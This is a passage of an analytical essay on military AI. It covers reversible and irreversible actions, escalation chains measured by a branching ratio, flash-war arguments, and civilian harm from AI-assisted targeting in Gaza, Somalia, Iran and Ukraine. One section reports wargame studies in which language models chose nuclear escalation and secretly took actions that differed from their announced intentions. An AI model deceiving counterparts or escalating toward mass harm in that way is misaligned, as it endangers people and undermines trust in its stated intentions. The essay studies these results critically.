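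Even a completed boarding might not have led to war. The boarding party could have left and the US government could have apologised, though China might not have accepted this. But The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

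An Iranian air-defence operator had far less time on 8 January 2020. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its forces expected retaliation. The operator mistook Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, which had just taken off from Tehran, for a cruise missile. A Revolutionary Guards commander later said that the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. The unit fired, killing all 176 people on board. If such errors took ten minutes on average to detect, 98% of them would go undetected in a ten-second window.

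The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time. In Iran, the fatal mistake happened without AI. A telephone call or a look at a flight schedule could have corrected it, but there was no time for either.

Passing the commit point does not guarantee escalation. The loss of PS752 did not widen the conflict between Iran and the United States. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired on two American jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The ship could not take back the shots, but because it had fired on its own side, no enemy had a reason to respond.

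### Which actions can a force take back?

Commanders can stop some actions long after they begin, but others leave no chance to reconsider. Even a fully reversed action may leave an impression on the opponent.

| Action | Last chance to stop it | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Any time before forces act | The opponent has seen the preparations and may have raised its own alert |
| Jamming | Any time, by switching off the transmitter | The opponent has lost messages or radar tracks and may suspect an attack |
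| Cyber intrusion | Before the code spreads or does damage | The opponent may not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack |
| Warning shot | Before firing | The opponent may think that the shot was meant to hit |
| Air strike | Before the aircraft releases its weapons | Deaths, damage and pressure to retaliate |
| Ballistic missile launch | Before launch | As for a strike, and the opponent may have to respond before the missile lands |

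This order ranks actions by how easily a force can stop them, which is a poor guide to how an opponent will interpret them. Jamming ends as soon as somebody switches off the transmitter, but Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that, in a nuclear crisis, NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. An officer who jammed a radar for two minutes by mistake could have given NORAD the second piece of evidence it needed for a high-confidence warning.

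An opponent can see bombers leave their bases but can't see the order that sent them or the discovery that the order was a mistake. When the bombers return, the opponent may conclude that the threat was a bluff, a rehearsal or a postponed attack. It may also remain more suspicious afterward, and so be more likely to believe the next alarm.

The opponent may also have responded by then. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm could lead one side to raise its readiness while it checks the information. The other side would notice and raise its own readiness, which would seem to confirm the original alarm. The American alert in November 1979 could have started such a sequence.

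The force therefore has a second, earlier deadline for correcting a mistaken alert, which is when the opponent notices it. The force can still recall its aircraft an hour later, but by then it has to correct the opponent's belief as well as its own. A direct line between the two governments, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, helps only if somebody has time to use it and the other side believes the explanation. If the opponent's systems respond automatically, the second deadline may come within seconds.

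### What waiting is worth

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored afterwards. If planners will learn more about the costs and benefits later, they should not develop the area now merely because the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, since waiting would let them use the new information. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) similarly finds that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible actions too readily.

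Suppose the coastal command thinks there is a 70% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Shooting down an airliner counts as 100 units of harm, and letting an attack succeed counts as 50. If the command had to choose at once, it should fire, because firing would cause an expected 30 units of harm and holding fire would cause 35. But suppose a second radar will identify the aircraft for certain in 30 seconds, and only 10% of real attacks would succeed during the wait. Waiting then causes an expected 3.5 units of harm, about a ninth as much as firing at once.

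| Chance that the aircraft is hostile | Expected harm from firing now | Expected harm from waiting 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.95 |

Waiting becomes less valuable as the command becomes more certain, and at 99% certainty the command should fire. A force with a more accurate system can therefore have a good reason to wait less. That reason no longer holds if the system is overconfident or the force underestimates the consequences of a mistake. If shooting down the airliner could also start a war, and therefore counted as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from firing at 99% certainty would be ten units, and waiting would again be better.

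Waiting has no option value if it will bring no useful evidence. If the radar picture stays just as blurred, waiting another 30 seconds only gives a real attacker more time.

### The price of delay

Failing to answer a real attack can also cause irreversible harm. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not fire in defence, and 37 sailors died. When the crew of the USS Vincennes fired on the Iranian airliner 14 months later, they knew that hesitation had led to deaths on the Stark.

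A nuclear-armed country that waits to respond to an attack could lose the ability to respond at all. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) opposes keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, but explains that the practice is meant to let a country that detects an attack launch its missiles before the attack destroys them. This leaves only minutes between detection and launch.

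An enemy can also exploit the kind of caution that helped Petrov in 1983. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that radar operators at Pearl Harbor explained away signs of the Japanese attack in 1941. An attacker might supply a harmless explanation for a real warning, or cause a series of false alarms so that operators hesitate to report the next one.

Option value does not always favour waiting, because waiting can also close off options. In the coastal command example, if the command is 70% certain that it faces an attack, waiting is better as long as fewer than about 86% of real attacks would succeed in the meantime. Above that level, the command should fire despite a 30% chance of hitting an airliner. An armed force with only seconds before impact may be in that position.

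A force can make delay less dangerous by ensuring it could still respond after a successful attack. According to a document that Podvig cites, the Soviet military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Because enough would survive, Soviet leaders had less need to launch in a hurry. They preserved their ability to respond by strengthening missile silos and building backup command posts and communication channels, none of which required more accurate sensors.

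These safeguards have their own risks. Barrett and colleagues warn that if both countries agreed to keep their submarines at a distance, one could exploit the other's confidence in the agreement to prepare a surprise attack at close range. Conventional forces also have a harder time absorbing a first blow. A frigate's captain can't be expected to accept losing the ship for another minute of checking, even if the navy could survive the loss.

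## What happens when two automated forces react to each other?

A captain who fires to save the ship also gives the other side a reason to fire. If software makes these decisions for both sides, they may exchange fire several times before anyone finds out whether the first shot was a mistake.

### The flash war argument

Scharre's case for taking flash wars seriously starts with competition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines make bad decisions but make them faster. Each side therefore has a reason to take people out of its decisions, even if neither wants to. A soldier who understands the consequences can follow a vague order to use force in self-defence without starting a war, but Scharre is not confident that software could do the same. Commanders may also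 be unable to end the fighting if they can no longer follow it.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how two automated forces might start a war by reacting to each other. Two swarms of armed drones are close to each other during a severe crisis. A swarm that waits may lose its chance to fight, so its software has to evade or strike first within a split second of detecting signs of an attack. The sign might be sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected turn by the other swarm or a simple malfunction. During the false alarms of the Cold War, missile flight times gave officers 10 to 30 minutes to double-check. The swarms would have no time to do so, and because rivals can't test their systems together, nobody could predict how their software would interact.

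As an everyday example, Altmann and Sauer cite two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. But the price took weeks to rise, and it stopped rising when one of the sellers noticed. They add that swarms need not escalate under all conditions, and that the mechanism requires both sides to have swarms.

### How long a chain of reactions lasts

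The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further reactions that one action directly triggers. If half of all mistaken shots draw a single reply, and half of those replies draw another, n is 0.5. When n is below 1, the average number of actions in the whole chain, including the first, is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

| Branching ratio | Actions per error | Actions from 10 errors | Actions from 1 error |
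| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose a force cuts its errors from ten a year to one. If n stays at 0.5, the number of actions that follow from its errors falls from 20 to 2. But if n rises to 0.95 at the same time, the number stays at 20, and the rise in n cancels the whole benefit of making fewer errors.

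When n is 1 or above, the sum has no limit and a chain can run away, growing until something outside it intervenes. Some chains still die out by themselves. If the number of reactions varies randomly in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution), about 18% of chains run away when n is 1.1, and 58% when it is 1.5. With n at 1.1, ten errors a year would give an 86% chance of at least one runaway chain, compared with 18% for one error. Accuracy therefore still helps by reducing the number of chains that start, but it doesn't shorten a chain once it has started.

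Lowering the rate of first errors does not change n, because n depends on how the two forces respond to what they see. In the earlier example of the radar and the jammer, there was no first error. Better perception might lower n if it helped a force recognise that a shot was stray, or raise n if the force noticed more of its opponent's preparations and responded to each one.

Speed does not appear in the formula either. If n is 1.5, the tenth round of reactions contains about 58 actions on average, whether a round takes a day or a second. But leaders can lower n during a crisis by calling the other side or ordering their forces to hold fire. They have ten days to do this if each round takes a day, but only ten seconds if each round takes a second.

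The two sides can also have different ratios. Suppose each action by the coastal command triggers 1.5 reactions from its opponent, and each action by the opponent triggers 0.5 from the command. The chain still dies out, because the product of the two numbers is less than 1. One mistaken shot by the command leads to an average of ten actions, including the shot itself. If the command halves its own ratio to 0.25, the average falls to four, even though the opponent's ratio hasn't changed.

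A force can therefore gain from restraint even without an agreement. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion, according to Breaking Defense. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to join or broke its word. However, the arithmetic does not include the additional ships a force may lose by answering fewer attacks.

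### Estimates from the stock market

Researchers have estimated branching ratios for financial markets, where every event has a time stamp. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied activity from 1998 to 2010 in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. They used a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists apply to clusters of earthquakes, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. This let them separate activity that responds to outside news from activity that responds to earlier activity.

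Researchers found that the branching ratio had risen markedly, and that growth in trading volume did not explain the rise. *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) reports that they attributed it to the spread of high-frequency and algorithmic trading. If they were right, automation made the market more reactive as well as faster.

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) challenged this result. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially, but evidence suggests it fades much more slowly. A review, *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), explains that the assumption biases the estimate. Under that assumption, late reactions may be misclassified as responses to news. Filimonov and Sornette later published their own account of the pitfalls of estimating n when influence fades slowly.

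The dispute casts doubt on the rise in the branching ratio and its link to automation, but not on the idea of the ratio itself. Experts disagree about n even after studying years of trades, so a defence ministry with a handful of incidents has little hope of measuring it precisely.

### Weapons take time to arrive

Scharre accepts that physics limits how fast most wars can go, since AI will not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. Scharre suggests that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, depending on the range, and that an exchange might last several hours. Even a very fast ground invasion would take days.

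A force that expects an impact in 20 minutes can spend most of that time checking whether the attack is real, unless waiting would leave it unable to respond.

This buffer disappears when weapons act almost as fast as software decides. Lasers and high-powered microwaves reach their targets almost instantly, and two swarms a few hundred metres apart have little more time to react. Cyber operations are the clearest case. Scharre notes that some Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he expects automation to displace people in cyber operations much sooner than elsewhere.

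A fast exchange can also contribute to a slower crisis. Suppose two automated cyber defences attack each other for 30 seconds, and one of them disables part of a network that carries nuclear warnings. Although nobody has fired a missile, leaders now have to decide whether the damage was an accident or preparation for a first strike, with less information than they had a minute earlier. Even if they have hours to decide, they may get it wrong.

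### War also needs political choices

Software might sink several ships in a minute, but governments would still have to decide whether to mobilise armies, attack new countries or keep fighting the next day. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no senior leader is likely to leave every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. It also criticises warnings about flash wars for relying on literature reviews and illustrative games rather than tests.

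CSIS ran a test in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening an ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and told only one group how far the rival had adopted AI. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

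This is weak evidence against flash wars. The experiment varied what people knew about a rival's AI, while the flash-war argument concerns machines that act before people can. The players had time to talk and chose their responses from a menu. With only 29 players, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Some players did worry that the rival's automated warning system would misread extra reconnaissance as a step towards war, which is the kind of reaction that the branching ratio counts.

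### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether having a crew on board explains the difference. In seven wargames, 28 people with military experience worked in teams of three to five as American planners. A fictional country had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was a drone. The other three learned that its crew of four had died.

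None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike regardless of the aircraft, the chance that none of those three would be a drone team is one in 35. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a separate survey of 158 US military officers, those who read about a lost drone also preferred milder responses, even compared with those who read about a lost crewed aircraft whose pilot survived.

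Replacing crews with machines may therefore lower the branching ratio, which is the best evidence against the assumption that automation must make conflicts more explosive. But in another game, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. *Game of Drones*, an earlier summary of this research, concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. If drones cut the branching ratio from 0.8 to 0.4, the average chain would shrink from five actions to about 1.7, so the total number of actions would stay the same if incidents became three times as common.

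The restraint also may not last. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, and one of the drone teams planned to send fighter escorts on later missions and threatened to use force if attacked again. People made the decisions in every game, and an officer knows without instructions that a drone matters less than a crew of four. Software that automatically returns fire will treat the two alike unless someone has programmed it to distinguish them.

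### What happened when players set the level of autonomy

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) comes closer to the flash war scenario because its wargame gave players autonomous systems to command. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A side that increases autonomy for this reason removes a human check as the crisis gets worse, which would tend to raise n when leaders most need to lower it.

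RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when the other side is signaling that it wants to de-escalate. It also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's result, since an attacker has less to fear from shooting at a machine. RAND calls the report exploratory. A wargame like this can show that speed could cause unwanted escalation, but not how often it would.

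### Language models as players

In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In each game, copies of a single model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one not trained with human feedback. Others have since reused the design.

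Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* whether an ordinary user could reduce the problem. They ran a version of the same game ten times per setting with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
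| None | 6.37 | – |
| Much less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction, which was less than 50 words long, cut violent escalation by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear actions, though the countries still became more hostile over the 14 days. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation produced a reduction of only 8%.

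Unlike a better sensor, such an instruction changes how a system reacts, so it could lower the branching ratio directly. But all eight countries received the same instruction, so the experiment can't show how a restrained country would do against an unrestrained one. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a force will hesitate to use an instruction that keeps the peace by making it lose.

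### Deadlines and accidents in Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with a model playing the leader of each of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne's scale scored the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

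Nine games had no explicit deadline and 12 had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, with a median peak escalation level of 175. It lost all four of these games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely against it. With a deadline, its median peak was 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every such game and won six of eight against the other models. These results suggest why a commander might reject a permanently restrained system, and why restraint in tests without a deadline may not last under one.

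Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. The deadlines were final turns, after which a losing side had no further chance to recover, and they did not give the models less time to think. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens as a commit point approaches than about decisions at machine speed.

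Payne's simulation also included accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. The same accident while it was issuing diplomatic protests might have led to a show of force. Accidents were no more likely late in a crisis, but their consequences were far worse because the models had already escalated so far.

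Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a crisis in which both sides feared a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, so the models tended to continue a chain of escalation.

Good average predictions did not prevent this. In the games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by only 85 points on average. But under deadlines, the models made their worst mistakes at the decisive moment. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. In one of those games, Gemini had already noted that the pattern might hide a real strike.

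### What simulations can show about real forces

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

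League and Dawson suspect that escalation may come more from the goals a game sets than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they can't tell which change mattered. If they are right, the aims that commanders give a system could affect the branching ratio more than the choice of model. Armed forces do give their systems aims, so this would not be very reassuring.

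Running a simulation thousands of times would not settle such questions by itself, because repeating a biased simulation gives a very precise wrong answer. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

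*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. Comparing models with people helps, but people in wargames don't face real consequences either, and Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes may make them take more risks than they would in a real crisis. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so neither group's behavior can be checked against a real case.

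None of these language-model experiments used real sensors or weapons, and a text-based crisis played in turns is very different from a swarm reacting within a split second. The results therefore cannot be used to set a value of n for the strait. Simulations are better suited to comparing versions of a system while everything else stays the same, as Elbaum and Panter did when they varied the instructions. A force could use them to test a proposal from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania for limits that automatically restrict AI systems once a conflict passes a certain intensity.

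The coastal command could also run two copies of its own software against each other and count how many reactions each action triggers on average. If the number is near or above 1, the command has found a problem it could fix without knowing anything about the opponent. A low number would be little reassurance, because the opponent's software is secret and may behave differently.

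## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced the total number of mistakes?

Only data from real strikes, not simulations, can show how often a force that uses AI hits the wrong people. But armed forces rarely publish their error rates or total errors, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, unnamed officials and groups that count civilian deaths.

### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects the army might kill. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000. An extract from the +972 report in Longreads (2024) adds that the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases, for instance by marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds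 on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army did not necessarily attack all of them, and the figure excludes bystanders killed in strikes. Abraham describes the army's policy on casualties as permissive, so a strike on a correctly identified militant could also kill other people.

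The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed but said that its output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviews lasted only seconds. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. An officer who checks only that the target is male will catch an error only when the system has marked a woman. If more careful reviewers had caught half the errors, about 1,850 would have remained.

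We can't tell whether Lavender lowered the error rate, because it is unclear how often Israeli officers would have been wrong without it. The number of errors is easier to judge. Officers who were wrong 20% of the time would have had to mark 18,500 people to match Lavender's total of 3,700 errors. If they had marked fewer than 3,700 people, they would have made fewer errors than Lavender even if they had been wrong every time.

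### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by training software to find people and vehicles in drone footage. It reached US special forces at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, cites. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars relies heavily on local reports of who died. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts:

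| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. To keep the number of harmful strikes at about nine, US forces would have had to cut the share of strikes that were harmful from 14% to 6%.

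The rise in the rate is less certain than the rise in the total. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 in the second. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference in rates this large about a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reproduces a January 2018 count of at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before. Most of that year had passed before Maven arrived. The looser rules also applied to about the last eight months of the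 "before" period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either the rules or the software. Comparing those eight months with the next eight would be fairer, but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

The US military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. If Maven contributed to only 15 of the 153 strikes, it can explain little of the increase. Its accuracy in Somalia is also uncertain. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain under uncertain conditions, but developers had trained them on footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

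Even the death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. Deaths in the two periods compared here total 104, though the periods cover only four years, so that total probably includes claims that Airwars considers weaker. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other forces' strikes may be counted as American. The US military's own figures are far lower. In 2019 its Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports. On the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians.

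Dividing the record by presidency reverses the trend in the rate of civilian deaths, but the total still rises. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' combined totals for strikes and ground operations. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, 67 actions killed at least 59 civilians, or 88 per 100 actions. In Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, or 49 per 100. Deaths per action nearly halved, while total deaths more than doubled.

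Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven caused the additional deaths. According to the investigation, other factors contributed.

An attack in Syria suggests how better detection could add mistakes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi while most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle,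 but without that detection nobody would have had to decide whether to attack.

### The war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, citing US Central Command, reports that they struck the 13,000 targets over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

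A faster campaign could still produce fewer mistakes in total if it ended the war sooner. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. But Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

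On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

Planners apparently believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. *CNN*, a summary by the Russian state television channel Zvezda, adds that a CNN source blamed intelligence analysts' excessive workload. Zvezda has an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, so this point needs better confirmation than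 the others.

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* suggests why the data might have been old. Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries. If its naval entries were older than the rest, the change in priorities led to more strikes on targets from the least reliable part of the database. An error rate averaged over all Iranian targets would then have understated the danger. Similarly, tests designed for a heavy missile attack did not accurately predict how the Patriot would perform in skies full of friendly aircraft.

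Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike differ. Some media reports blame over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. The New York Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helps intelligence officers identify points of interest in Maven but does not directly create targets.

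These accounts are compatible. Maven may have passed on an outdated entry, which an officer then approved. Better image recognition would not necessarily have helped in that case, and planners without AI could have made the same mistake. The pace of the first day probably made the mistake harder to catch, but it can't explain why nobody had corrected the entry in the years before the war.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a local television station. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the government had not yet directly accepted blame, and O'Connor found that the inquiry was still unreleased in late November. Without the findings, outsiders can't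 tell how much the database, the software and the review each contributed to the failure.

If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%, and at that rate 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. A slower staff that was wrong ten times as often would also have made 13 mistakes after striking 1,300 targets. The real number of mistakes may be higher or lower, and some may go unnoticed because a strike on an empty building or a lone driver attracts less attention than one on a school.

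The warnings failed partly because users could ignore them, as happened at Knight Capital, where nobody acted on the system's e-mails. A targeting system could withhold a target until somebody had checked a recent image to confirm what it was being used for. This check would slow the campaign most where the data were oldest.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone.

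Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was fully autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer stored terrain images for navigation, and its code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. An operator apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station, where it was supposed to choose a final target, such as a propane tank, by itself.

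The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the propane, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The deaths therefore do not show that its software mistook people for something else. More accurate recognition might have killed more people by guiding the drone to the propane. A person had chosen a petrol station in a city as the destination, and improving the drone's accuracy would not change that choice.

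The drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it back after launch. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May, and Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza mentions no deaths from the Ukrainian tests. No error rate can be calculated for either side, because it is not known how many drones each has launched or how many hit their intended targets.

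### Where AI may have reduced harm

The clearest reported benefit in Iran was to American aircrews. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it took for threat intelligence to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The speed was used to warn crews rather than to strike more targets. Faster warnings may also reduce the pressure to escalate, since Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that a dead crew provokes a much stronger response than a lost machine. But the general's statement is not a comparison of losses with and without the system, and it concerns American lives rather than Iranian ones.

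Even the Minab case gives some support to the view that AI can reduce mistakes, because the software's warnings about old data were right. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could challenge such assumptions for every target, which no human staff has time to do. Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. He also says that AI which merely copies existing tasks can repeat old errors faster.

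The US military has confirmed that Maven helped to identify targets for one set of American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. Local reports put the civilian deaths at up to three, according to Airwars, and the Pentagon later admitted one. That toll is low, but one operation isn't enough to tell whether it would have been higher without Maven. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The company may be right about some strikes, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

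A larger total number of mistakes doesn't prove that AI made a given war worse. Without AI, the force might have attacked the same targets with less information or used more bombs on each one, but it might also have left many of those targets alone. A fair comparison depends on what the force would have done without AI, which strike counts alone can't show.

### Civilian harm is only a proxy for escalation

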